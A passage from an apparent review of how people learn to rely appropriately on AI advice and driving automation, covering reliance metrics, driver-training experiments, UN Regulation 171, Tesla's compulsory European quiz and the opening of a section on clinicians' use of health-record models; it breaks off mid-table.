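A user who accepts right advice may have relied on it, or may have reached the same answer already. Counts of accepted and rejected advice cannot distinguish the two. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers had not agreed on a measure. Ten of the experiments used simple rates of *over-reliance* (accepting wrong advice) and *under-reliance* (rejecting right advice). Another ten compared the user's answer before seeing the advice with the answer afterwards, using two ratios:

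- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases in which the user starts out wrong and the AI is right. It is the share of these in which the user switches to the AI's answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases in which the user starts out right and the AI is wrong. It is the share of these in which the user keeps their own answer.

The remaining two looked at whether the AI's influence on the final decision was beneficial or harmful.

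*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions from 10 datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. They mostly kept their original answer whoever was right, so the 80% figure is weak evidence that they could recognise the AI's errors. A course that taught these people to doubt the AI more would probably have made their decisions worse, since its advice was right 77% of the time.

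Plain accuracy, which 16 of the 22 experiments reported, can also mislead, because it rises whenever people accept more advice from a system that is usually right. Even a score labelled "appropriate reliance" can have this fault. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), more detailed advice with explanations raised the share of advice that participants handled correctly from 61.8% to 66.9%. Participants had become no better at telling right advice from wrong, but they accepted more advice. Because 75% of the advice was right, someone who accepted all of it without looking would have scored 75%.

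### How experiments can mislead

Many studies have no untrained comparison group. Only eight of the 101 participant groups in the 44 driver-training studies received no training, and only four of the studies tested people both before and after. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70 among people who learned about language models by playing the part of one. It fell almost as much, from 4.91 to 4.54, in a comparison group whose material also discussed AI's limitations. Without that group, the role-play would have appeared to cause the whole fall.

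Errors are often far more frequent in tests than in practice, partly for convenience. If a system is wrong once in 200 cases, each participant would have to judge about 2,000 cases to meet ten errors. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, half of the advice was wrong. At that error rate, even Course A would look like a success. If rejection rates stayed the same, its users would handle 70 in 100 recommendations correctly, compared with 67 or 68 for untrained users. Course A beats no training only when more than about 47% of the advice is wrong. If 1% were wrong, its users would reject about 50 correct recommendations for every error they caught. Real users' rejection rates would probably also change, because people who seldom meet errors have less reason to look for them.

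Medical experiments have a similar problem, because disease is often more common in their test cases than in ordinary practice. *Association of Clinician Diagnostic Performance With Machine Learning–Based Decision Support Systems* (Vasey, Ursprung and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 37 studies of diagnostic software, in which a median of 44% of test cases had the condition. Six of the studies used unselected patients and the clinical information that doctors would normally have. In those six, 16 of the 20 results tested for statistical significance showed no significant difference in performance when clinicians used the software, compared with 49 of 107 across all 37 studies.

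At realistic error rates, each person may see only a few errors, which makes d' unreliable. Someone who sees four wrong answers and rejects them all has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. Peters and Scharlau avoided this by adding 0.5 to every count, which turns four out of four into 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

*Participants may expect a trick.* In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI coding agents, one participant noticed an obvious error, suspected a trap and checked the next round more thoroughly. Participants were better at finding hidden defects immediately after a visible failure, but less so if the agent got something right in between. An experiment that plants its errors close together may therefore measure the alertness that each error produces. Researchers sometimes use a cover story to hide their purpose. Puppart and Aru told students that their study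 was about motivation in solving maths puzzles. Peters and Scharlau also used a cover story in their laboratory experiments, and excluded computer science students, reasoning that they were less likely to believe it.

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people, often doing tasks unrelated to their own expertise. The results may not carry over to a radiologist or a control-room operator.

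### How long do the effects last?

Tests often follow the lesson within minutes. Puppart and Aru's students spent about four minutes on the full text and then went straight to the puzzles, so the experiment could not show what they would remember a week later. Clerc and colleagues tested their pupils after two days and list the lack of a longer follow-up as a limitation.

The most encouraging evidence comes from research on deepfakes. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) used videos of one to five minutes and a few practice questions with explanations to train 524 people to spot AI-generated faces. Five months later, 342 of them took the test again without another lesson, and their accuracy had not declined significantly. But the test reused images from the one they took straight after the training, and those who returned may have been more interested than those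 who did not. They also judged 20 new images, which is a better test of lasting skill, but the study had no untrained group for comparison. Geissler and colleagues handled the problem of familiar images better by giving each participant a different set at a follow-up two weeks later.

Good performance with help does not guarantee a lasting skill. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people judged whether information was true or false over four weeks. Talking to a chatbot made their judgements more accurate, but their accuracy on new items they assessed alone declined from week to week. The study tested an aid rather than a training course, so it is only an analogy, but it suggests that trainers should test users without prompts or hints.

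Nobody has worked out a schedule for refresher training. After reviewing the driver studies, the National Academies could not say whether people should take a course before or after they start using a system, how long the course should be, or how often they should repeat it.

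## Does training correct what drivers misunderstand about automated cars?

Training usually improves drivers' knowledge of a driving system but has much less effect on their behaviour at the wheel. Some of the improvements in behaviour have been little more than extra caution. Nearly all the evidence comes from quizzes and simulators.

### What drivers believe, and where they get it from

Some owners treat a Level 2 car, which requires constant supervision, as if it could drive itself. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, surveyed about 600 regular users of Level 2 systems. Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53% said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of users of Tesla's Autopilot and 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel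 on mapped highways, which may partly explain why its users were the most comfortable.

Mistakes about particular limits can be even more widespread. Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023), in *What does an Automated Vehicle class as a hazard?*, showed 96 British drivers video clips of roads and asked whether it would be safe to switch on a car's automation there. Before any training, 92 of them thought it would be safe on a road with poor lane markings. Their reasons included light traffic, good weather and a clear view, which make a road easy for a person to drive. The drivers had been told only that an automated vehicle can do some or all of the driving, so their answers show what people assume about such cars in general, not what owners believe about their own.

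Buying a car does little to correct these assumptions. *Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor* (Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which at least a quarter of buyers heard nothing from the salesperson about their new car's assistance systems. The usual fallback is the owner's manual. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared manuals from 12 carmakers and found different names and activation speeds for the same function, so a driver who changes brands may have to learn the limits again.

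Many drivers learn by trial and error rather than through training. This can work for faults that turn up every few miles, but it teaches nothing about rare ones and may undo what a driver has learned. Zhang, Guo and colleagues cite a study by Beggiato and colleagues (2015) of drivers getting used to adaptive cruise control. Limitations the drivers never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models. A driver who has read that the car may not brake for a stationary vehicle, and then drives for months without encountering one, may come to believe that it will.

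### What the courses teach

When the National Academies reviewed 44 studies of driver training, they sorted the content into six types:

| Content | What it covers | How often taught |
|---|---|---|
| Function | How the system works, including its sensors and displays | 81% |
| Procedures | How to switch it on and off | 59% |
| Limitations | Situations within its design conditions that can make it perform badly | 53% |
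| Purpose | What it does and why someone might use it | 36% |
| Operational design domain | The conditions it needs in order to work | 29% |
| Responsibility | What the driver must do while it is on | 28% |

The percentages are shares of 58 entries, because a study that covered two systems counts twice. Only a fifth of the studies published their training materials, so the reviewers mostly relied on short descriptions, and some courses may have covered more than those descriptions mention.

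Driver training seems to emphasize the wrong things. A driver could finish a typical course knowing how the radar measures the gap to the car ahead, but not which roads the system was designed for or who is responsible for watching them. Courses on Level 2 systems were somewhat better. Of the twelve entries for these systems, eight covered limitations and five covered responsibility, but only three covered the operational design domain.

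The reviewers concluded that researchers had so far tested only the preliminary *efficacy* of training (whether it works under ideal conditions), not its *effectiveness* (whether it works in ordinary life). About half of the studies used a driving simulator and about a quarter used real roads. A simulated system may not behave like the one in a participant's car, and one research team warned its participants about this. Researchers also often measured knowledge and trust only after people had both taken the course and driven with the system, so either could have caused the result.

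There is no validated test of a driver's mental model. Each team writes its own questions, so a ten-point gain may mean something different in one study than in another. The participants were mostly licensed drivers aged 25 to 55. No experiment tested training for novices or for people who drive for a living, such as lorry drivers.

### Better quiz scores, similar decisions

One pair of experiments closely examined whether drivers use what they have learned. In *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding*, Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025) at Penn State taught 60 drivers about adaptive cruise control, lane keeping assistance (which steers the car back when it starts to drift out of its lane) and a Level 2 system. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, funded the work.

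All 60 drivers watched a video explaining how to use each system and what its limits were. Twenty of them received no other training. Another 20 also learned about drivers' own weaknesses, such as trusting the system too much and losing track of the traffic. The remaining 20 took a quiz before the video, saw the right answers and discussed their mistakes with the experimenter.

Knowledge improved in all three groups, and most among participants who had discussed their mistakes. Their scores on adaptive cruise control rose from 62% to 91%, while those who only watched the video improved from 70% to 82%. Some of the discussion group's advantage may come from memory, because the final test repeated questions whose answers they had just seen.

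The drivers then went into a simulator, where they had to switch a system off when they thought it had reached one of its limits and leave it on otherwise. Each group made the right decision about 70% of the time, with no significant difference between them. Accuracy depended far more on the situation than on the course. Drivers were right 98% of the time in heavy traffic, but only 48% of the time when the lane lines had faded and 43% of the time in a dark tunnel, even though the video had covered both lane markings and poor light.

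Part of the explanation is that the simulated systems never failed. A few drivers said afterwards that they left a system on because nothing seemed to be going wrong. The scoring was also strict. A driver who keeps adaptive cruise control on in a tunnel but watches the road closely has not necessarily done anything dangerous. But real systems also often keep working beyond their stated limits, and drivers may learn from this that they can ignore the limits.

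The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Each group made 160 decisions, which would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points if the decisions were independent. Because decisions by the same driver tend to be alike, the difference would have to be larger to have the same chance of being detected. The experiment also had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the basic video improved decisions. The drivers who had learned about their own weaknesses kept a steadier position in the lane than the others. That may reflect greater caution, but the researchers had not measured anyone's steering before the training, so these drivers may already have been steadier.

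A second experiment, with 60 new drivers, compared ways of teaching the same material. Half of the drivers learned from a video and half in a Hyundai on a test track. In each group, some only watched a demonstration, while others practised by answering questions during the video or by driving the car. Learning in the car raised quiz scores more than the video did. Neither the setting nor the practice made a significant difference to drivers' decisions in the simulator.

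The 60 drivers had just completed a course on the system, and the average score on it afterwards was between 85% and 93% in every group, but they still had 28 collisions in 540 trials (nine trials each). Twelve drivers, or one in five, crashed on a sharp bend, where adaptive cruise control does not slow the car to a suitable speed. Another eight collisions happened in heavy traffic when the cruise control failed to keep its distance. Only 10 drivers recognised that lane keeping assistance was unreliable when the vehicle in front hid a lane line. That limit is harder to notice than the one caused by fog, because the road looks normal.

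In earlier work, Boelhouwer and colleagues also found that a good score on a knowledge test did not predict how people used the automation in a simulator, so they left the test out of their next experiment.

### Does the format matter on a real road?

Some evidence on training formats comes from real traffic. Zhang and colleagues in Michigan recruited 36 middle-aged and older drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping assistance. One group read extracts from owner's manuals. Another read a short summary on a tablet, with pictures of situations where the systems may fail. A third practised in a simulator on eight such situations, including a motorcycle that the cruise control might not detect, a car braking hard ahead, and a lane closed with traffic cones.

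The illustrated summary improved understanding most. In the drive on real roads, people who had read it switched on lane keeping assistance 1.4 times as often as those who had read the manuals, and adaptive cruise control 1.45 times as often. Zhang and colleagues describe this as safer engagement, but how often people switch a system on doesn't indicate whether they chose the right moments. The increase could mean that drivers stopped avoiding a helpful system out of uncertainty, or that they now use it where it fails.

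Carmakers could improve on their manuals cheaply with a summary that puts each of the system's limits next to a picture of the road where it applies. This would also suit people who will not spend an afternoon in a simulator. That conclusion is better supported than the claim that clear text beats practice. At Penn State, drivers learned more in a real car than from a video, and a simulator lesson may have been worse at conveying the facts that a quiz later tested.

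A course's emphasis may matter as much as its format. Zhang and colleagues in Michigan cite work by Singer and colleagues (2024) in which training that stressed a system's capabilities over its limitations made drivers overconfident, even though the training was accurate.

### Learning when to switch the automation on

Researchers at the University of Southampton developed a course on judging whether conditions are suitable for switching the automation on. The imaginary car in their studies could drive itself on a motorway in good conditions, but needed some monitoring in others, such as light rain. Bright glare, potholes, debris, sharp bends and faded lane markings were reasons to leave the automation off.

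In the online study by Merriman and colleagues, all 96 drivers read a nine-page manual. Half of them then watched 20 clips of real roads, decided whether it would be safe to switch on the automation in each, and read an explanation of the right answer. On a test with 20 new clips, their average score rose from 9.8 to 17.8, compared with a rise from 11.1 to 13.9 for those who read only the manual.

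The video course's apparent success is hard to interpret because 17 of the 20 test clips showed unsafe conditions. Someone who answered "no" every time would have scored 17. The training clips had the same proportion, so the course may have taught people that the answer was nearly always "no". Trust in automation fell in both groups, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

A simulator study helps to settle the matter. Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023), in *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, compared 15 drivers who had no training, 15 who read the manual and 15 who took the video course and learned a procedure for switching the automation on. Each driver met two safe roads and three unsafe ones, with potholes, debris or glare. Adding up their decisions gives these totals, with *d'*, the measure of how well people tell two kinds of case apart, calculated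 from them:

| | Switched on in unsafe conditions (of 45) | Stayed off in safe conditions (of 30) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 29 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Owner's manual | 14 | 6 | 1.3 |
| Video course and procedure | 15 | 3 | 1.7 |

Both kinds of training roughly halved the number of unsafe activations, and the drivers who took the course were as willing as untrained drivers to use the automation when it was safe. They had therefore become better at judging when to use it, at least in this small sample. This is some of the best evidence that driver training can change decisions. Drivers who took the course did not make significantly more correct decisions than those given the manual, but they found the task less mentally demanding and gave fuller reasons for their choices.

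Most of the benefit came from situations with glare, where 12 of the 15 untrained drivers switched the automation on, compared with one of those who had read the manual and two of those who had taken the course. Some of the untrained drivers reasoned that the car's sensors would work better in glare than their own eyes. That guess was reasonable but wrong for this car, and a sentence of instruction was enough to correct it.

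With potholes, however, ten of the 15 drivers who had taken the course still switched the automation on, and none of the ten mentioned the road surface when explaining why. They may not have noticed the potholes, or may have thought them harmless. If they did not notice them, more teaching about the car's limits would not have helped, because the problem was how they looked at the road.

Some drivers also made mistakes when there was debris. Most of them saw the first obstacle, waited until they had passed it, and then switched the automation on without considering that there might be more ahead.

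The comparison also makes the manual look more effective than it would be in real life. The researchers gave people 45 minutes to read nine pages and tested them straight afterwards. Of the drivers in the study who said they had read their own car's manual, only 10% had read all of it.

### A tutor that teaches during the drive

Boelhouwer and colleagues tried teaching drivers when they needed the information. Their prototype tutor spoke to the driver and projected pictures onto the windscreen, but never told the driver whether to switch the automation off. It introduced each function on a quiet, straight road, reminded the driver of relevant limits as a difficult situation approached, and explained any mistake afterwards.

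Nineteen people drove a simulated Level 2 car with the tutor, and 19 others read a brochure for ten minutes before driving it. In the first session, the tutor group left the automation on when it was unsafe 13 times out of 95, compared with 27 for the brochure group. The tutor group also took over earlier in some scenarios, including one where they did so an average of 11.3 seconds before a possible collision, compared with 3.5 seconds for the brochure group.

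But the tutor was still giving reminders during that session. The researchers switched it off for a second session on the same day, and the groups no longer differed significantly in how often they used the automation correctly. After two weeks, 11 people from each group returned for a third session, again without the tutor:

| Third session | Left on when unsafe (of 44) | Took over needlessly (of 44) |
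|---|---|---|
| Tutor | 2 | 15 |
| Brochure | 6 | 7 |

The tutor group made fewer dangerous mistakes, but they took over needlessly about twice as often. Calculated from these totals, d', a measure of how well people tell safe situations from unsafe ones, is about 2.1 for both groups. People who had learned from the tutor were therefore more ready to take over in both kinds of situation, but no better at telling them apart.

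Boelhouwer and colleagues similarly suggested that the tutor's repeated warnings about limits had made drivers more conservative. They pointed out that a needless take-over is usually harmless and may be the better choice in an ambiguous situation. That defence is fair where the alternative is a crash, but drivers who keep taking over lose whatever safety and comfort the automation would have provided. The tutor group had fewer collisions in every session, but the numbers were small and none of the differences was statistically significant, so it is unclear which approach would prevent more accidents.

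A deployed tutor would stay in the car, so its performance in the first session is more relevant than it would be for a classroom course. It could remind drivers of rare failures before they forget them, and a software update could revise its lessons when the driving system changes. It is still unclear how to keep months of warnings from teaching people to distrust a system that is usually right. Telling drivers when they have taken over unnecessarily might help, but the prototype did this and its drivers still became over-cautious.

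### Watching the road and still not braking

The experiments so far leave open whether a driver who knows the system's limits and keeps watching the road will step in when needed. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested this on a track for Volvo. Drivers supervised a highly reliable system for about half an hour. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a bin bag that the system would not avoid.

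In one study of automated driving, researchers gave 76 drivers explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibilities. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of them hit an object while looking straight at it, because they expected the car to deal with it. The researchers concluded that these drivers had not understood that they needed to act.

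The driver in the Mountain View crash was probably playing a game on his phone, but distraction can't explain the Volvo collisions. Simple ignorance can't explain them either, at least if the drivers had taken in the instructions. A person can know that a car may fail to brake for an obstacle and still expect it to brake when they see one, because they heard the instruction only once and the car has handled everything else for the past half-hour.

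Acting on a known limit therefore takes more than remembering it. The driver has to notice the relevant condition, connect it with the limit, accept that the car will not cope this time, and take control soon enough. Southampton's drivers may not have noticed the potholes. Many of Penn State's drivers must have seen that they were in a tunnel, but did not treat it as a reason to intervene. The Volvo drivers looked at the danger and still waited for the car to act. A quiz mostly tests whether people remember the limit, so they can score well and still make poor decisions.

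In the Volvo study, more than a quarter of the attentive, instructed drivers crashed, which is far too many for instruction to serve as the main protection. Instruction may still help, since most of the drivers avoided the object, and an obstacle that suddenly appears from behind another vehicle is a demanding test.

Better automation could make the problem worse, as Bainbridge's argument implies. AAA, the American motoring organisation, road-tested five Level 2 systems and found that something went wrong about once every 8 miles, mostly with the steering, according to 2022 results cited by Zhang and colleagues at Penn State. Drivers of those cars were often reminded that the automation was fallible. A driver whose system goes wrong once in several thousand miles gets almost no such reminders, which is much closer to the conditions on Volvo's test track.

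A course could try to change drivers' expectations directly by taking them somewhere safe and letting them feel the car fail to brake. The Penn State results are a reason for caution, because driving the real car round a track did not significantly improve drivers' decisions. However, those drivers practised using the systems rather than going through a series of staged failures, so the idea still needs a proper test.

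### How the lessons change at Levels 3 and 4

Most of this concerns cars that need constant supervision. At Level 3, drivers are allowed to stop watching the road until the car issues a takeover request, so training has to cover how to resume driving. Drivers must recognise the request and check the traffic before taking control. Shaw and colleagues (2020) turned these steps into a procedure called CHAT ("check, assess and takeover"), which the National Academies describe as a way of helping drivers remember what to do. Of the 44 studies in their review, 19 included Level 3 systems.

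Results from those studies do not transfer easily to Level 2, where a system can fail without warning. In a car that offers both levels, drivers may most need to learn how to tell which one is active, because the car feels much the same in both.

A Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop, so nobody has to take over in an emergency. A robotaxi passenger therefore needs no training in supervision. The owner of a Level 4 car still decides when to switch the automation on, so Merriman and colleagues built their course around that decision. They taught drivers five steps: recognise the alert, understand it, decide whether conditions are suitable, prepare by moving into the correct lane, and act.

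Under SAE's definition, a Level 4 system should not operate outside its design conditions, so it should not start in the glare that caught out the untrained drivers. Merriman and colleagues argue that early versions may not meet this standard, because no manufacturer can test every combination of road and weather. In their simulator, the automation was always available, even with tyres and barrels scattered on the road. A car that behaved like this on a public road would have a design fault, and the driver's training would be a backup against that fault.

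The Southampton study also revealed a problem with teaching drivers a fixed list of unsafe conditions. Some drivers left the automation off on the safe roads because traffic was heavy or another driver was behaving erratically. Neither condition was on the list, so the researchers marked these decisions as wrong. On reflection, they thought this caution was safer, and recommended teaching drivers to leave the automation off whenever they consider the road unsafe, even if the list allows them to use it.

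## Will drivers take the training, and what do compulsory quizzes test?

Many drivers will take a short lesson if the car offers it during a drive, but most will not go looking for one. Regulators and carmakers have started to require some instruction, but still very little. Drivers in the Netherlands have to pass a two-question quiz before they can switch on Tesla's driving system, and neither question covers the system's limits.

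### Lessons that drivers choose to take

Most drivers neither seek nor receive formal instruction in partial automation, according to the AAA Foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025). Its researchers studied what kind of training drivers would use. At a one-day workshop, experts from several fields discussed four options: a booklet or flip-book, a video to watch on the car's central screen while parked, a demonstration by a person in the car, and interactive lessons during the drive.

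The researchers then showed draft materials to four focus groups of people who owned cars with partial automation. These owners had learned mainly by trial and error, mostly in the car or with family and friends. They wanted easy-to-use training that they could take at their own pace. Although they liked learning in the car, they rejected the idea of a demonstration by someone such as a dealer's employee.

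Relying on dealerships to train drivers when they collect a new car would leave some drivers untrained. Many buyers hear nothing from the salesperson about the assistance systems, and a demonstration at the dealership doesn't reach a partner who borrows the car or someone who later buys it second-hand.

The last stage was an experiment on real roads. The researchers asked people to drive a 2023 Ford Mustang Mach-E, which they described as a prototype, along a simple 107-mile route using its partial automation. They provided training materials but did not explicitly tell anyone to use them. Half the participants could watch a video while parked. For the other half, the car offered short interactive lessons at preset points along the route. Everyone also had a flip-book on the passenger seat. Cameras recorded the participants, who filled in a survey afterwards.

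More than 80% of those offered the interactive lessons completed most or all of them, and the majority appeared to pay attention. Participants were significantly more likely to report using these lessons than the video or the flip-book. Timing may explain this as much as interactivity does, because the lessons came up during the drive, whereas drivers had to set off later or stop to watch the video.

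Asking people what they would use was much less informative than looking at what they had used. Between 66% and 74% said they would use each type of training if a rental car offered it, although they had used the types to very different extents.

Ordinary drivers would probably complete fewer lessons than the participants, who knew they were in a study, were driving an unfamiliar car and had no errand to run. The researchers also chose a route where they expected light traffic, and started lessons only where the road was straight and no traffic was merging. A commercial version would have to find such moments by itself on any road. The experiment did not test whether the lessons worked, and drivers in other experiments have completed courses without making better decisions afterwards.

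### What carmakers must explain

In Europe and many other places, a carmaker needs an authority's approval before it can sell a car with partial (Level 2) automation. The rules are in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) and in force since September 22, 2024. The regulation's term for these systems is "driver control assistance systems".

Paragraph 5.6 requires the maker to give drivers information beyond the owner's manual, such as a video or web page, that is free, easy to access and understandable to a non-technical audience. The many required subjects include the driver's responsibilities, the system's limitations and how to override it. Makers must not mislead customers about what the system can do or how automated it is.

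The original regulation does not require makers to test drivers on any of this. It sets conditions for vehicles and imposes no duties on drivers. Its drafters acknowledged in the introduction that neither the regulation nor the approval authority could guarantee that drivers would review and understand the material. As further steps, they pointed to updating driver education, including reassessing drivers, and to agreeing on a common standard for controls and signals, which would help people who change brands.

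The regulation also requires makers to describe the *system boundaries*, the limits within which they designed the system to assist. This is close to an operational design domain. Makers must tell the approval authority which boundaries the car can detect. They must also document any it cannot detect and justify why this does not affect safety.

Drivers most need to know about the boundaries the car cannot detect, because it cannot warn them when it crosses one. Carmakers already have to compile much of the information a good lesson would need, but paragraph 5.6 requires them only to explain the boundaries to drivers, not to identify the ones the car cannot detect.

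Regulation 171 relies more on monitoring drivers than on teaching them. Above 10 km/h, the car must prompt drivers to put their hands back on the wheel after five seconds, or after ten if it can confirm that they are watching the road. It must also alert them after they have looked away for five seconds. These limits are far stricter than Autopilot's three minutes at Mountain View. But the drafters acknowledged that monitoring systems cannot directly detect when a driver's mind is wandering. The rules also might not have prevented the collisions on Volvo's test track, because those drivers were already watching the road.

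### From providing information to asking for confirmation

Later amendments have drivers confirm that they have read the information. In September 2024, Britain proposed that drivers acknowledge correct use, according to *UN R171* (2024), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The amended regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) includes a similar requirement for systems that can start motorway manoeuvres, such as lane changes, without the driver's command or confirmation.

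When the car is stationary, it must ask the driver to confirm that they have read and understood the material required by paragraph 5.6. It must ask at least once a month, or every three months per user if it can tell its users apart. If the car can establish that a driver has already responded, it does not have to ask them again.

The schedule is a sensible way to reach people who share a car. It is less suited to software that changes, because the clause does not require the car to ask again after an update, even one that changes what the driver needs to know. The clause also sets no penalty for ignoring the request, and a driver can confirm without having read anything. Even a driver who has read everything may not act on it, as the Mountain View crash suggests.

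Another amendment may reach drivers at a better time. If a driver repeatedly fails to pay attention, the car must disable the system for at least 30 minutes. It must then ask the driver to read the information, no later than when they switch the car off. The request goes to people who have just shown that they have trouble paying attention, although someone who has reached their destination may not want to study.

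UNECE's members adopted a second set of amendments in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. These allow cars to start manoeuvres themselves on other roads as well as motorways. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists better monitoring of drivers and mandatory reports of serious incidents, but no test of what drivers know.

When a UNECE working group discussed the draft in January, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and whether anyone had evaluated them before amending them. Norway's representative raised a similar question. The chair of the task force that wrote the draft replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the last one. That does not answer whether the earlier versions were safe enough, and if drivers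 misunderstand the existing functions, adding new ones makes the problem worse.

China has been developing its own standard, GB 47955-2026, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. A September 2025 draft would prevent drivers from switching the system on until the car had confirmed that they had completed training. That would be stricter than asking drivers whether they had read something, because the car would need a record of the training. But the record would show only that a driver had gone through the material. Whether they learned to recognise the system's limits would depend on what the training covered and whether it ended with a worthwhile test.

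### Tesla's two questions

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, on April 10, 2026. Stumpf's *Tesla Drivers Must Pass A Quiz To Enable FSD In Europe* describes the compulsory tutorial that came with it. The tutorial explains what each button does and how to tell when the system is active. The driver then has to pick the picture that shows the system active, and answer whether they are responsible for operating the car safely while it is on.

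Stumpf suggested that the tutorial and quiz help Tesla meet the requirements of Regulation 171. They may help it to inform drivers, but the original regulation does not demand a quiz, and this one covers very little of what paragraph 5.6 tells makers to explain:

| What the maker must explain | What the quiz asks |
|---|---|
| The driver's responsibilities and appropriate use | Whether the driver is responsible |
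| How to switch the system on and off, and what its displays and messages mean | Which picture shows it active |
| How, and how far, the system assists the driver | Nothing |
| Its capabilities, limitations and boundaries | Nothing |
| What the car does when it reaches or exceeds a boundary, or when the system fails | Nothing |
| How to override it | Nothing |
| How it changes between modes and to other systems | Nothing |
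| How it detects inattention and handles private data | Nothing |

The two subjects are good choices. Drivers need to know which functions are on, and researchers' own courses often leave out responsibility.

The quiz questions are easy, though. The one about responsibility has an obvious answer, which a driver can give without changing what they expect the car to do. Explicit instructions about responsibility did not prevent the crashes in the Volvo study.

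Drivers could also pass the quiz quickly by guessing. According to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a section of its owner's manual, drivers must watch a video and pass a short quiz before they can use the system, but anyone who gives a wrong answer takes the quiz again. Allowing retakes is reasonable if the aim is to make sure everyone has seen the right answers, but passing is weak evidence of what a driver understands.

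The answer about responsibility would be different in a car that is legally self-driving. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person who is in a position to control such a car but is not driving it is a *user-in-charge*, and is generally protected from prosecution for how the car drives itself. *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a review on the British government's publications site, also distinguishes self-driving technology from driver control assistance, under which the driver remains fully responsible. As both kinds of car become common, it will matter more that drivers know which kind they are in, and a quiz could usefully test that too.

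A better quiz would show drivers particular roads and ask whether they should expect to intervene. It might include low sun, a stationary vehicle or a faded lane line, if these are limits of the system. Nearly all the untrained drivers in the Southampton study misjudged the road with poor lane markings. The quiz should contain as many suitable roads as unsuitable ones, so that drivers cannot pass by always choosing the cautious answer.

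Writing such questions for Tesla's system would be harder than for cruise control, because a machine-learning system's weak points are harder to identify and can change with an update. RDW warned that the European and American versions of the software are not directly comparable, so a Dutch owner who learns from American videos may be learning the limits of a different system.

Even a much better quiz might have only a modest effect if it tested just knowledge, since the Penn State drivers scored well on their quiz and still made poor decisions in the simulator.

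### What the Dutch figures show

In June 2026, RDW reported in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system since its approval, without any "relevant incidents". It also said that it had increased Tesla's mandatory reporting from once a year to once a month.

The record is encouraging but short, at about 600 kilometres per car, and RDW did not say what counts as a relevant incident. Even if none occurred in those 24 million kilometres, that could be partly chance. When no events occur in a given distance, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval at three events in that distance, which here is one per 8 million kilometres. The figures therefore cannot rule out a rate of serious incidents that would matter once millions of cars had the system.

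They also can't be used to measure the quiz's effect, because drivers had to pass it before using the system and there is no comparison group. RDW attributed the system's safety to strict, continuous monitoring of the driver. In April it called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, but in June it called it "at least as safe".

Better data may be slow to arrive. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, complained in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that the European Union has no central agency to monitor crashes involving assisted driving. In the United States, manufacturers must report such crashes to NHTSA, which can investigate them and order recalls.

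Many more Europeans may soon take Tesla's quiz. Nearly a dozen countries have followed the Netherlands in approving Tesla's assisted-driving system (Faisal, 2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*). Approval for the whole European Union needs votes from at least 55% of member states, representing 65% of its population (EV Magazine, *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels*). The responsible committee has discussed the system at two meetings without voting, and the draft agenda for December 15, 2026 is the first to mention a possible vote. The European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must first make safety-related changes (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

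Tesla could use a wider launch to test whether a compulsory quiz changes how people drive. It could randomly give half of its new users the present quiz and the other half one with questions about the system's limits, then compare how often drivers in each group become inattentive or fail to take over in time. If 10% of drivers were locked out for inattention in their first month, a trial with 20,000 drivers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to about 9.2%. The cars already monitor the driver's attention, so the main extra work would be writing the new questions.

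## What should clinicians be taught about the models in their health-record systems?

Clinicians should learn how often each tool they use is wrong, for which patients, and what to check before acting on its output. For example, a nurse who receives sepsis alerts needs to know that most of them are false, and that she shouldn't dismiss her own suspicion of sepsis just because no alert has appeared. Few clinicians seem to have been taught this kind of thing. In the United States, makers of health-record software will soon no longer have to disclose the information needed to teach it.

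### Where the models are and how to check them

An electronic health record is the software in which a hospital or practice keeps its patients' notes, test results, prescriptions and messages. Its older forms of decision support follow rules that someone wrote, such as a warning when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. Machine learning now also calculates risk scores, triggers alerts, drafts replies to patients, writes notes from recorded visits and summarises long records. Each of these can go wrong in its own way:

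| Tool | A failure to look for | A check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
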